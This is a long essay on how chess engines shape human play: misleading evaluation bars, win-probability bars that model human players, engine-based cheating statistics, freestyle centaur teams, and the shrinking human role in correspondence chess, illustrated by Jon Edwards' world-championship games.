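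The engine correctly evaluated Grischuk's move as losing against best play. But the spectators were wrong to judge how bad the oversight was by the size of the score, since a player who simply leaves a bishop to be taken gets about the same score.

Shah had once made a similar mistake. At the Qatar Masters in 2015, after checking with a computer, he told the Indian grandmaster Pentala Harikrishna that a different bishop move by his opponent would have left Harikrishna in deep trouble. Harikrishna asked what would have happened if he had just castled. Shah had no answer, because castling was not among the engine's top three replies and he had not looked at it. The evaluation was correct, but White would have had to give up a pawn and play energetically to prove it. Like anyone reading an evaluation bar, Shah had known which side was better but not why.

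### Worse on paper, better in practice

An evaluation can also make a position look easier than it is, as it did in the second game of the 2021 title match. Magnus Carlsen, playing White against Ian Nepomniachtchi, chose an early move that gave Black a slight edge, according to the engine. Anish Giri, who was commentating with Judit Polgar, suggested that the move might take Nepomniachtchi out of his preparation. Later the engine evaluated the position as exactly even, but both commentators preferred White. Giri's reason was that he had never seen Black's arrangement of pawns and queen, so Black could not rely on familiar patterns to find moves.

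Phil Price, who described the game on a statistics blog during the match, concluded that Carlsen had deliberately played an "objectively" worse move that gave him better practical chances. The game ended in a draw, but one of Price's readers notes that Carlsen later made a big mistake and had to scramble for the draw, so the result does not show who judged the position better. Another reader suggests that Carlsen's team may have found the early move by analyzing it for longer, since engines dismiss some moves at first and then accept them. In that case, he gave up less than the evaluation bar suggested, and the surprise came from better engine work.

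Whether a worse move can be the better choice depends on how likely the opponent is to go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe move gives a player an expected score of 0.55 whatever the opponent does. A risky move gives 0.45 if the opponent finds the right reply and 0.80 otherwise. If the opponent finds it with probability p, the risky move is worth

0.45p + 0.80(1 − p),

which is more than 0.55 whenever p is below about 0.71. An engine in effect sets p at 1 and ranks the safe move first. Against an opponent who is short of time, p might be 0.5, and then the risky move is worth 0.625. *Game Intelligence* (2023) draws the same line between moves that are optimal for a machine and moves that are optimal for a person. The hard part is estimating p, and a player who expects too many mistakes from the opponent will just end up with a worse position.

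### Bars that predict people

If the usual evaluation bar measures the wrong thing for human games, it could be changed to measure something else. The simplest proposal, in *Eval Bar World Championship 2024*, comes from a viewer called LittleMissChess2001, who wanted the engine behind the bar weakened from a rating of about 3500 to the players' own 2700. Another user objected that computers calculate differently from people, so it is very hard to make an engine miss the moves that a human would miss.

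A model trained on human games avoids this problem. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the move predictor Maia, already used Stockfish's evaluations to estimate how often people win from a position. In *Automated Chess Commentary's Sorry State And Possible Improvements*, the programmer Bram Cohen proposes going further with a model that would take the position, both ratings, the time control and the time left, and output the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Training would minimise the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the result. If the model gives a player a 70% chance of winning, a win adds 0.09 to the score and any other result adds 0.49, so the expected score is lowest when the forecast matches the true probabilities. Cohen would add a move predictor similar to Maia, so that a commentator could say that the obvious move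 fails to a reply that even strong players are unlikely to see.

Norway Chess introduced a bar of this kind in its 2025 tournament broadcast. Mehmet Mars Seven, an economist at King's College London, built it to estimate winning chances from the position and the clock. In an example from Norway Chess' *Spillteori*, an engine scores a position at 0.0, while the new bar gives White a 35% chance of winning. The bar moves sharply when a player runs low on time. The organisers say that its predictions were more realistic than the traditional bar's and that commentators nicknamed it the "Magical Bar". However, they are promoting their own product, which they still call a beta version.

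*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) provides better evidence that the clock matters. Dziwniel and Lu trained two nearly identical models on Lichess games but gave only one the clock as an input. That model predicted the correct result from 64.9% of test positions, compared with 60.8% for the other. In positions where the player to move had less than 5% of the starting time left, humans blundered 11.6% of the time and the model with the clock 11.4%. The model's rate fell to 9.0% when it was given the same positions with false inputs showing plenty of time. An ordinary evaluation bar would show the same evaluation in both cases. The test games were played online, nearly nine in ten of them at blitz speed or faster, by players rated mostly 1200 to 2500, so the figures do not apply directly to grandmasters with two hours each. *Otter* (2026) combines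 the clock with each game's last 20 moves, on the reasoning that momentum and habit also affect what people play.

### Grading players by the engine

Websites and broadcasters also use engines to grade a whole game. The basic measure is average centipawn loss, where a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. If the engine scores its best move at +0.50 and the move played at +0.20, the player loses 30 centipawns, and these losses are averaged over all of the player's moves. Accuracy scores convert such losses into a percentage. In *Broadcast after Game Ends*, a Lichess user complains that the site colours inaccuracies blue, mistakes yellow and blunders red in finished broadcast games, even for viewers who have switched the evaluation off.

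Official reports now use these grades as praise. FIDE's *Sindarov storms to Candidates victory* (2026) calls a draw between Hikaru Nakamura and Matthias Bluebaum exceptionally accurate, with 99% for both players. It also says that Bluebaum simplified early, the game was completely balanced by move 25, and the evaluation did not change in the remaining 16 moves. Avoiding centipawn losses is much easier in a position like that than in a sharp one.

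In the first game of the 2026 title match, Javokhir Sindarov scored 98.5% for accuracy and Gukesh Dommaraju 98.6%. These scores don't reflect the difficulties Gukesh faced. The New Indian Express' *World Championship* reports that he had to solve problems in the opening and used more than 90 of his 120 minutes for the first 40 moves, with no time added per move. This brought him close to the point at which people start to blunder. Dziwniel and Lu found that the average human loss rises from 60 centipawns a move with ample time to 136 when the clock has nearly run out.

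An average also doesn't show how a player's losses were spread across the game. Someone who loses 10 centipawns on each of 40 moves has the same average as someone who plays 39 perfect moves and then loses four pawns' worth on the last. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) adds that a player who is precise only in simple positions can have the same average as one who gets more precise as the position gets harder.

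Accuracy does not reliably identify the winner either. Wesley So had the highest accuracy at Norway Chess in both 2022 and 2023, but Carlsen won the first event and Nakamura the second. Seven's alternative for the tournament, Game Intelligence, credits players for taking risks that succeed. Like IQ, it has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. King's College London's *Academic brings research insights to global audience* (2025) reports a record score of 161 for Carlsen and lists Viswanathan Anand as the most accurate player. Norway Chess pairs Game Intelligence with "Missed Points", which counts one point for a losing blunder in a won position and half a point for one in a drawn position. Missed Points is easier to follow than centipawns, but it still relies on the engine to determine which positions were won.

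### Agreement with the engine as evidence

A score that earns a champion praise can make people suspect a less famous player of cheating. Because engines are so much stronger than people, a cheat who copies an engine's moves will agree with it more often than an honest player would. Such agreement became grounds for an accusation at the top level in 2006, when Veselin Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, published figures on how often Vladimir Kramnik's moves in their title match matched those of the engine Fritz. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* lists what nobody knew about the figures, including how long Fritz had thought about each move, how many of the moves were forced, and how often an honest elite player would match Fritz.

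Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, said at the time that no valid method existed, and then built one. His test checks whether a player's moves correlate "too closely" with those of strong programs, as *Littlewood's Law* (2013) puts it. "Too closely" has to mean more closely than an honest player's moves would at the same rating. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) says a player rated about 2100 is expected to choose Stockfish's first move about 50% of the time. The rate rises only from 39% at a rating of 1400 to 61% at 2800, so even elite players differ from the engine on about four moves in ten.

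The test then measures how unusual a result is in standard deviations:

z = (matches found − matches expected) / standard deviation.

If a player is expected to match the engine on 50 of 100 moves, and each move is treated like a coin flip, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A player with 65 matches is three standard deviations above the expected number (z = 3), and an honest player should score that high about once in 750 performances. This calculation is only a screening. A full test, which takes hours per game, estimates how likely a player of that rating was to find each move. It usually clears the player, because the positions had more forced or obvious moves than normal.

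When enough people play, some honest players will also get rare results. Tournaments under FIDE produce nearly 100,000 performances a year. A screening result of z = 4 has odds of about 1 in 30,000, so about three honest players a year should reach it by luck. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s reached z = 5 on the screening but scored only four points out of nine. Regan makes the same point with golfers on a University at Buffalo page. If 10,000 good golfers each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of a hole-in-one, two should get one, and nobody should suspect them. But if someone had secretly marked ten golfers beforehand and one of those ten got a hole-in-one, that would be surprising. In chess, the equivalent of the mark has to be independent evidence, such as a phone found in the toilet. An accusation based on engine matches does not count, because it uses the same information twice.

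How much a positive test means also depends on how common cheating is. Regan puts the rate at about 1 in 10,000 for chess in person and about 1 in 50 online. As an illustration, suppose that 100,000 people play in each setting and that a test catches every cheat but also flags one honest player in 1,000:

| Setting | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Share of flagged players who cheated |
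|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Online | 2,000 | 98 | 95% |

A statistical result that is strong evidence of cheating on a website is weak evidence in a tournament hall. Regan therefore treats z = 2.5 as the minimum for statistics to support other evidence, and would consider a judgement on statistics alone only around z = 5. *The Crown Game Affair* (2013) describes this exception for odds of about a million to one.

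Such strict thresholds protect honest players but miss some cheats. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis confessed after officials confronted him with Regan's data. But Fabiano Caruana said he takes the calculations with "a large grain of salt", because he knows of a cheat the system missed, and Regan conceded to TIME that his test is not very sensitive. A strong player may need help with only one or two critical moves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human* (2022), and that hardly changes an average. Turk and Polson propose looking at moves in order and checking whether accuracy rises just after a position becomes difficult. Their method also corrects for repeated checks during a tournament, each of which gives an honest player another chance to be flagged. In simulations it caught 98% of blatant cheats and almost none of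 the subtle ones, but they have yet to show that it works on real cheats.

Kramnik, who was accused of cheating in 2006, later questioned a run in which Nakamura scored 45½ out of 46 in online blitz games. His suspicion rested on results rather than on how often moves matched an engine's, but the reasoning has the same weakness. *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (2024) calls it the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent player has such a streak (2.86% by the paper's estimate) with the chance that a player with such a streak is innocent (99.6%).

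The paper is right about the fallacy, but its reassuring 99.6% is much less certain than it looks because it depends on how common cheating is assumed to be. Bayes' rule gives that figure if one player in 10,000 cheats and every cheat produces such a streak. With Regan's online rate of 1 in 50, it gives only 58%. That isn't a fair estimate for Nakamura either, because the online rate covers every anonymous account and Kramnik picked out the streak afterwards.

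Models of human play may make engine agreement less useful as evidence of cheating. Cohen points out that a program able to predict a player's likely moves and thinking times could also help someone cheat. Its moves would look like those of a person of a chosen rating having a good day, rather than Stockfish's.

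## What did human partners add to engines, and why did it shrink?

In centaur chess, a human and an engine choose each side's moves together. Garry Kasparov launched the idea in León, Spain, in June 1998, thirteen months after he lost to Deep Blue. He and Veselin Topalov, each using a computer, drew a six-game rapid match 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov said this was because the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

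An engine can help almost anyone play better, even if the human adds nothing to the engine's play. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of 84 recent chess studies, calls this improvement augmentation and distinguishes it from synergy, in which the team plays better than either member alone. A club player who copies every move from Stockfish gains more than a thousand rating points, but the team is no stronger than Stockfish alone.

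The freestyle tournaments, eight online events between 2005 and 2008, came closest to testing for synergy. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, which was developing the chess computer Hydra, sponsored them with the German magazine Computerschach & Spiele (CSS). Entrants could use any help, including grandmasters. In the early events they could also let an engine play by itself, so teams and unaided engines competed in the same tournament.

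### Two amateurs with three home computers

Two Hydra machines were the favourites in the 2005 Freestyle tournament, but neither reached the quarter-finals, as ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports. One had 16 processors and no human involvement, and scored 3½ out of 8 in the main tournament. The other had 32 processors and a human who could intervene, and scored 4. The extra half point can't be credited to the human, because the second machine had twice the processors and ran a barely tested version installed two days earlier.

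Three of the four semi-finalists in the 2005 PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament were grandmasters with computers. Shortly before the final, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world. The fourth semi-finalist, an anonymous entry called ZackS, won the final 2½–1½ against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600. ZackS turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton, rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, rated just under 1400. The Elo formula predicts that Cramton, without a computer, would score about half a point in a hundred games against a 2600 player.

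They had used three ordinary PCs, one borrowed from Cramton's father. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was helping them. He denied it and joked that even the devil's help would probably have been within the rules, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

Kasparov drew the general lesson from the result that a weak human with a machine and a good process beats both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) quotes a passage from Kasparov's 2017 book in which he credits the winners' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions.

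The second half of the formula fits the final well. The first half is harder to establish, because the amateurs' three PCs never competed without them. ZackS finished ahead of an unaided Hydra, but Hydra was a different program on different hardware. The amateurs' later record also suggests that their 2005 result was unusually good for them. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) includes a rating list of 118 entrants with at least 15 freestyle games. ZackS was 33rd, with a score of 57.7% over 65 games, which is respectable for two club players but well below the top. Cramton reached the final again in 2008, under another name, as the eighth qualifier.

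### What the partners did

The amateurs' contribution began before the game. Stephen said he had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server where the tournament took place. In the third game of the final, he and Cramton chose a line of the Sicilian Defence that he had tested in hundreds of those games. They picked a slightly inferior move order because they guessed correctly that Dobrov, who rarely played this line, would answer it with the reply they had studied most. On move 16 they played a pawn push that Stephen had found in a correspondence game. They had more time on their clock then than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds.

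Once a game went beyond their preparation, they acted as arbitrators between the engines. ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005) prints their own account of the routine. They listed candidate moves, usually no more than three, from their own experience or the engines' suggestions. Each of them investigated different lines, and then they compared how two engines, Shredder and Fritz, judged the promising ones. They considered knowing how each engine evaluated certain types of position to be one of their main strengths.

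The amateurs sometimes overruled the engines. On move 23 of the same game, nearly all their engines preferred a small pawn move. The amateurs moved the queen instead, because they thought it would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns. He moved his queen, and they played the engines' pawn move one turn later. They won, but that doesn't prove the queen move was better, since it may only have been equally good.

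A human could also direct the engine's search past its horizon, the depth limit that had made Deep Blue miss the perpetual check in 1997. If a person plays out a promising line on an analysis board, the engine starts from a later position and so searches further along that line. The clearest example comes from the sixth event in 2007, where the team Flyingfatman faced Mission Control, a Rybka engine that ran on 32 processors without human help. The team chose a sharp opening that was popular at the time and left known theory on move 21. Mission Control kept replying quickly. On move 24, after a short analysis with their computers, the team began an attack that worked only because of a sacrifice six moves later. Mission Control found the sacrifice after searching for 11 minutes on move 26, when its position was already lost.

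This took time, and freestyle players had only about an hour for a game. ZackS admitted that they often could not solve complicated positions before they had to move, and they were nearly eliminated in an earlier round for this reason. The Czech team Equidistance had four players and six computers, and coordinating them kept the team in constant time trouble.

*Freestyle* (Nickel, 2008), an account by a correspondence grandmaster who played in the events, reports that the first seven champions all had strong hardware, a good opening book (a file of stored opening moves) and advanced knowledge of engines. "Strong" overstates the hardware of one champion, ZackS. Only three of the seven entries included a grandmaster or international master. Nickel writes that people who always thought they knew better than the computer lost, and that people who trusted it blindly usually lost to strong teams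 unless they had overwhelming hardware. He says it was often unclear whether the human or the engine was in charge.

### When the engines played alone

At the second event, in 2006, each side had 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, less than in 2005. Vigi Varkey let Rybka play by itself on a single Pentium PC, as Nickel explains in *Freestyle tournament*, and scored 7½ out of 8 in the main tournament. Four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone, and most of the 30 titled players failed to qualify.

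A centaur still won the final. Hydra's sponsor, who played as Zor_champ, had entered the engine without a human in 2005, but this time he played alongside it, with Hydra running on 64 processors. Varkey's opponents had prepared for his engine and he finished outside the top three, but another Rybka entry came third. A year after the amateurs' victory, ChessBase's *Before the 3rd PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament on June 16-18* announced a longer time limit for the next event, 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, to relieve the time pressure on centaurs facing unaided engines.

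The pattern of 2006 repeated in 2007. Mission Control came first in the sixth main tournament, ahead of 111 other entrants, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). In the final, three weeks later, it scored 4 out of 9 and came sixth out of ten, behind five teams. Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of Rybka, won the final with his wife Iweta. Both were international masters.

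The difference may be partly because an unaided engine is predictable. Few opponents in a main tournament could prepare for Mission Control, but the finalists had three weeks and could study its games. If so, the humans in the finals contributed largely by choosing openings in which a known engine goes wrong. This is real synergy, but it would not help much against an unfamiliar opponent.

Some of the humans also did less than the results suggest. The international master Dennis Breder, who played as Klosterfrau, tied for second in the 2007 final, but he played only two of his nine games as a centaur and left the rest to his engine and its opening book. Flyingfatman's human partners had also left their engine to play the first six rounds of the main tournament alone, and joined in only for the last three, which were mostly draws.

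From the seventh event on, entrants had to enter every move by hand, mainly because automatic play caused crashes and disconnections. Entrants could still copy an engine's moves, but the standings no longer distinguished those who did from the teams. The June 2007 final is therefore the last in the series in which teams clearly finished ahead of an engine playing alone, but it does not show when their advantage disappeared.

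By then even the world champion found it hard to help an engine. In November 2007 Viswanathan Anand and Vladimir Kramnik played two rapid games against each other, each with a computer's help, and drew both. According to Nickel, Anand said it was quite difficult at that speed to improve on the computer's moves. Anand also noticed that one of his prepared openings worked only against people without computers. By 2008 many strong entrants also used the same engine, which gave opposing teams less to disagree about. ChessBase joked about the "phalanx" of Rybka users among the finalists, who included Larry Kaufman, who later operated the Leela odds bots.

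### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on what kind of human skill mattered. They identified 112 players who had entered centaur or engine tournaments by 2017 and also collected their ordinary tournament games since 2000. The sample covers 39 national federations and 3,281 tournaments. The study defines engine chess as a format in which a human selects and adjusts the engine beforehand but chooses no moves. Comparing the same people across ordinary, centaur and engine chess removes many of the differences between separate groups of players.

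| Format | Games analysed | Draws | Average length in half-moves | Effect of a player's own rating on winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,929 | 39% | 80 | 0.0048 (p < 0.0001) |
| Centaur | 905 | 54% | 100 | 0.0001 (p = 0.80) |
| Engine | 122 | 77% | 140 | −0.0208 (p = 0.60) |

The last column gives coefficients from a statistical model that predicts wins, draws and losses. Each is the change in the logarithm of the odds of winning rather than drawing, per rating point. The p-value is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if rating made no difference. An extra 100 rating points multiply the odds of winning rather than drawing by about 1.6 (e^0.48) in ordinary chess, but by only about 1.01 in centaur chess. A higher rating still made centaurs less likely to lose, but only very slightly.

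Krakowski and colleagues also ran Bayesian tests and read them as strong evidence that neither the human's nor the engine's rating mattered in either format, but the finding is much more secure for centaur chess. The published figures for centaur games imply a standard error of about 0.0004, which rules out an effect close to the 0.0048 found in ordinary chess. For engine games the standard error is about 0.04, eight times the effect in ordinary chess, so the 122 games show almost nothing about the value of a player's rating.

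Engines mainly reduced mistakes. Krakowski and colleagues used Stockfish 10 to count moves that were far worse than the best one. Other things being equal, these were 16% as common in centaur games as in ordinary games. Exceptionally good moves were 42% as common, perhaps because an opponent who makes no mistakes gives a player fewer chances to play them. Owning a better engine did not measurably help, since everyone could download the best ones cheaply or for free.

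Some people were nevertheless consistently better at centaur chess than others. Krakowski and colleagues measured this skill from a player's earlier results in the same format. An increase of one standard deviation in this skill raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points. In engine games, a similar increase lowered the chance of losing by 8.4 points, but that effect was no longer statistically significant in the smaller sample of 74 games with known engine ratings. The skill had no detectable connection with a centaur player's ordinary rating. The researchers found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners, and ten of them had studied computing or data science. Six had an official chess rating, averaging 1994.

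The study concludes that engines made chess skill obsolete in these formats and made skill at working with engines valuable. This supports part of Kasparov's lesson, because good partners need not be strong players. But the study compares teams with other teams, so it leaves open whether the good partners improved on their engines. A person who rarely interferes will look skilled beside one who keeps replacing good moves with bad ones. Klosterfrau's 2007 result would count as skill at centaur chess, although his engine played most of the games alone.

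The measure may also reflect things other than skill. The study's controls include the engine's rating but not the computer it ran on, so some "skilled" players may just have had faster machines. Krakowski and colleagues also searched extensively but could not find a single source that explained exactly how people added value in engine tournaments.

The sample also provides little evidence about the strongest players, because the average rating is only slightly above 1800. The average rating of centaur players fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014 because strong players increasingly stayed away. Krakowski and colleagues got the same result when they reran their analysis on 2005 to 2008 alone, when the field was stronger, so the departure of the strong players is unlikely to explain the finding. However, no one has tested whether a world-class grandmaster could have helped a 2017 engine.

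### When does an override pay?

Suppose that each position has one right move, that the engine finds it 99% of the time and the human 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The human is then right and the engine wrong in 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.8% of positions, while the engine is right and the human wrong in 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8%. In a 40-move game, the human will therefore prefer a wrong move to the engine's right one about eight times. The human will prefer the right move to an engine error about once in three games.

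A human who overrides the engine at every disagreement would do great damage, so the benefit depends on telling these cases apart. Let t be the share of useful overrides the human makes, out of all the positions in which only the human has the right move. Let f be the share of false alarms, out of all the positions in which only the engine has it. Overriding raises the team's accuracy if

0.008t > 0.198f, or t/f > 24.75.

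The human has to be about 25 times as likely to override when the engine is wrong as when it is right. This threshold is the engine's odds of being right divided by the human's. Here the engine's odds are 99 to 1 and the human's are 4 to 1, so the threshold is 99/4 = 24.75. If the engine improves to being right 99.9% of the time, its odds become 999 to 1 and the threshold rises to about 250.

The table pairs one human, who is right 80% of the time, with three generations of engine. This person makes half of the useful overrides (t = 0.5) and raises a false alarm in 1% of the cases where one is possible (f = 0.01), so t/f is 50.

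| Engine alone is right | Positions where only the human is right | Positions where only the engine is right | Threshold for t/f | Team is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 18% | 2.25 | 93.8% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 19.8% | 24.75 | 99.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.08% | 19.98% | 249.75 | 99.7% |

The human removes more than a third of the weakest engine's errors but more than doubles the strongest engine's error rate, from 0.10% to 0.26%. Although the human's judgement is just as good with the strongest engine, useful overrides are a hundred times rarer and there are slightly more opportunities for a false alarm.

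Overriding the engine can be worthwhile more often than this calculation implies, because it treats all errors as equally harmful, and some chess errors do much more damage than others. Many positions have several good moves, so a false alarm may lose almost nothing. If avoiding an engine error saves ten times as much as a false alarm loses, the threshold at 99% falls from about 25 to about 2.5. ZackS's queen move in the final may have been an override that risked little.

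Independence is a doubtful assumption too, because positions that are hard for an engine are often hard for people. Correcting for this works against the human. Suppose the engine is right in 99% of positions and the human still finds 80% of the right moves overall, but only 20% of those the engine misses. Then only the human is right in 0.2% of positions, and the threshold rises to 96. A person gains most from overriding when the engine's errors are easy to recognise. Freestyle players knew that engines could not search beyond their horizon, so they knew where to look for errors. An engine that searches deeper makes fewer such errors, and its horizon is less useful as a guide to where the remaining errors are.

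### A team made of two programs

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, built artificial centaurs to find out how much a weaker partner can contribute. They were inspired by the freestyle events, where they say centaurs consistently ranked highest. That is true of the finals, but engines playing alone won the main tournaments in 2006 and 2007. In their team, Maia, the network that imitates human moves, stood in for a human player rated 1900. The engine was a Leela network that chose moves without searching ahead. When the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves.

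Each team's score is the share of points it won in 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish. In the first experiment the partners were nearly equal. Maia scored 0.400 alone and Leela 0.352, and choosing between them at random gave a score in between. When a newer version of Stockfish acted as manager, looking only one half-move ahead, the team scored 0.478. A much deeper search by the manager raised this only to about 0.50, although the manager would have scored 0.942 at depth 15 by playing its own moves.

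Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that the strong manager's skill was a disadvantage, because it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself and so could pick moves that Maia and Leela could not follow up. They also trained a manager that was given the position but neither of the suggested moves, and that learned which partner to choose from results alone. It scored 0.544. An "oracle" that tried out both moves against the actual opponent before choosing scored 0.799.

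This agrees with the override calculation. When two partners are equally reliable, the threshold for t/f is 1, so any manager that does better than guessing helps. The threshold rises as the gap in reliability widens. In three further experiments, Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same, used increasingly strong Leela networks, and strengthened the opponent to match. Both Stockfish and the trained manager still beat Leela alone at the smallest gap, but neither did at the two larger gaps.

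The oracle still achieved synergy at the largest gap, though it rarely chose Maia's moves. So a much weaker partner could still contribute a few valuable moves, but the managers could not identify them. Shoresh and Loewenstein checked whether the positions in which the trained manager chose Maia had recognisable features, such as the pawn structure, the number of pieces or the safety of the king, and found only small differences. A simple weighted combination of such features chose the same partner every time, which leaves a human with no rule of thumb for when to override the engine.

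The oracle's result overestimates what any real team could achieve, because the oracle could look up exactly how this opponent would reply. Some of Maia's "valuable" moves may only have led a particular version of Stockfish into a mistake. The largest gap in the experiment was also modest, since even the strongest Leela did not search, while the engines that people consult do. But the simulation may also underestimate human partners, because the manager could only pick one of two moves. A freestyle team could prepare an opening, test its own ideas and ask the engine to look deeper at a suspicious position. Correspondence players have days for each move, which gives them time for this work.

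## What is left for the human in correspondence chess?

Correspondence players have the time that freestyle players lacked. They once mailed their moves on postcards and now enter them on the server of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which allows engines, databases and tablebases. In the 32nd world championship final, players had 50 days for every ten moves, according to MercerMe's *Hopewell resident is correspondence chess champ*, and the tournament took more than two years. In a team final that began in September 2024, each player started with 50 days and gained five more for each of the first 50 moves, according to ICCF's *MT-Rittner/Fin Board 3, Horst Rittner Team Tournament Final Board 3*. Players in that final could also claim results from the seven-piece tablebase. A person still decides on and enters every move, whatever the engine suggests, and a typing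 mistake counts as a move.

Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd final in October 2022, has given the most detailed account of what a person can do in this situation. He ran the computing department at Princeton University for years before retiring to play full time. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he says his two servers can search nearly 100 million positions a second. He told Carter (2022), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that he spent 12 hours a day for years on the final and the preparation for it.

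### From twelve wins to two

Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in the 1960s with a score of +12, meaning twelve more wins than losses, and finished three points ahead of the field. Edwards won the 32nd with +2. In his essay *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he compares the two results and says he needed considerable luck. The winning score had been falling for some time. The winner of the 24th final had six wins and no losses (ICCF, *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final*), and the winner of the 29th had three wins (ICCF, *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*).

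Even +2 overstates how eventful the 32nd final was. Its 17 players played 136 games, and 17 of those had a winner. One player accounted for 13 of the losses, drawing three games and then suddenly resigning the rest. Of the other four decisive games, one turned on a wrong move entered on the server, which lost a piece at once, one on an overlooked checkmate in a level position, and one on a resignation whose motive Edwards questioned. The fourth was an ordinary win by the Russian player Sergey Osipov. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) also counted one normal decisive result in the 120 games that did not involve the player who resigned 13 games.

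Edwards benefited from the wrong move, which his opponent had entered through a clerical error. Four players tied for first with 9 points out of 16, and Edwards became world champion on a tie-break called Sonneborn-Berger, by 68.25 to 68. It adds up the final scores of the opponents a player beat and half the scores of those the player drew with, so a win adds half the opponent's score more than a draw would. All four leaders had beaten the player who resigned. Edwards had also beaten the player who entered the wrong move, who finished with 8 points, while the other three leaders' second wins were against two players who finished with 7½. His second win therefore added 4 more tie-break points than a draw would have, and theirs added 3.75.

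The human partners in this final affected the results most visibly when they did harm. In the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, Alex Relyea recalls a similar case, a tournament with 54 draws and one win. Another participant points out that the loser had dropped a piece in a roughly equal position.

Later events have produced even fewer wins. The 34th final began in December 2024. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, writes that 54% of its games had finished by 23 August 2026, "unfortunately all in draws". If the final has the usual 17 players, that is about 73 games. If 4% of games at this level had a winner, a run of 73 draws would occur about one time in twenty (0.96^73), so the true share is probably below 4% if the finished games are typical. They may not be, since players can agree to draws early in quiet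 games and play on in games that someone still hopes to win. In the 32nd final, however, the last 38 games to finish were also draws (47 by another of Edwards's counts). Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments.

### Two surprises and a plan

Edwards believes people can still find ideas that engines miss, and he cites his own games as evidence. Two of his wins depended on an opening move he had prepared before the game.

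The first was against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, rated 2594. They followed a line of the Sicilian Defence that a specialist book had analysed up to move 20. The book recommended castling next, leading to an ending with a queen and bishop each and an extra pawn for White. Engines of the time evaluated this ending as good for White because of the pawn. But the bishops moved on opposite-coloured squares, so White's bishop could never challenge Black's control of the dark squares, and Black could set up a blockade there that White could not break (a fortress). Edwards moved a rook instead, which led to an ending with the same bishops but rooks in place of queens. He judged this ending to be winning, and he won in 77 moves. By his account, the difference between the two endings was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate, but a person who knew such endings could work it out.

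The second was against Evgeny Lobanov, the Russian correspondence champion, in a tournament that began in 2017. On move 12 Edwards played a bishop move that seems to let Black trap and win a knight at the edge of the board. But four moves later White can sacrifice the bishop next to Black's king and win by force. Edwards says an engine left on the position before move 12 rejected the bishop move for days. When he entered the moves up to the sacrifice and started the engine there, it confirmed that White was winning. The freestyle teams used the same method to direct an engine past its horizon, but they had minutes rather than days.

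Edwards had a reason to look at the bishop sacrifice, since he had published a book about that type of sacrifice. Lobanov had often played the opening without his engine flagging the danger. He saw it on move 14 and gave up a knight for two pawns to avoid the main line, but still lost. About a month after the game ended, Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and chose a routine queen move, so the idea was unfamiliar to at least one elite player, and engines had missed it too. The win is weaker evidence of a human contribution, because Edwards attributes it partly to sanctions that kept Russian players from getting powerful computers.

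Edwards places both wins in the period before neural networks made engines much stronger. He writes in his essay that "everything has changed" since, and that people's main hope now may be slow manoeuvring in positions with locked pawns. He told Carter that engines are still "miserable planners" in such positions. His example is his 119-move game with Osipov in the 32nd final.

Edwards chose a sideline of the Vienna Opening because Osipov had played it inaccurately before and because it keeps many pieces on the board. On move 10 he played a knight move that the engines rated poorly but that helped him lock the pawns. By move 29 neither side could easily attack. Edwards then wanted to force a black pawn from b6 to b3. If it got there, White's king could shelter behind it while both rooks moved to the other side and broke through. He checked the final arrangement with an engine, which confirmed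 that it was winning for White.

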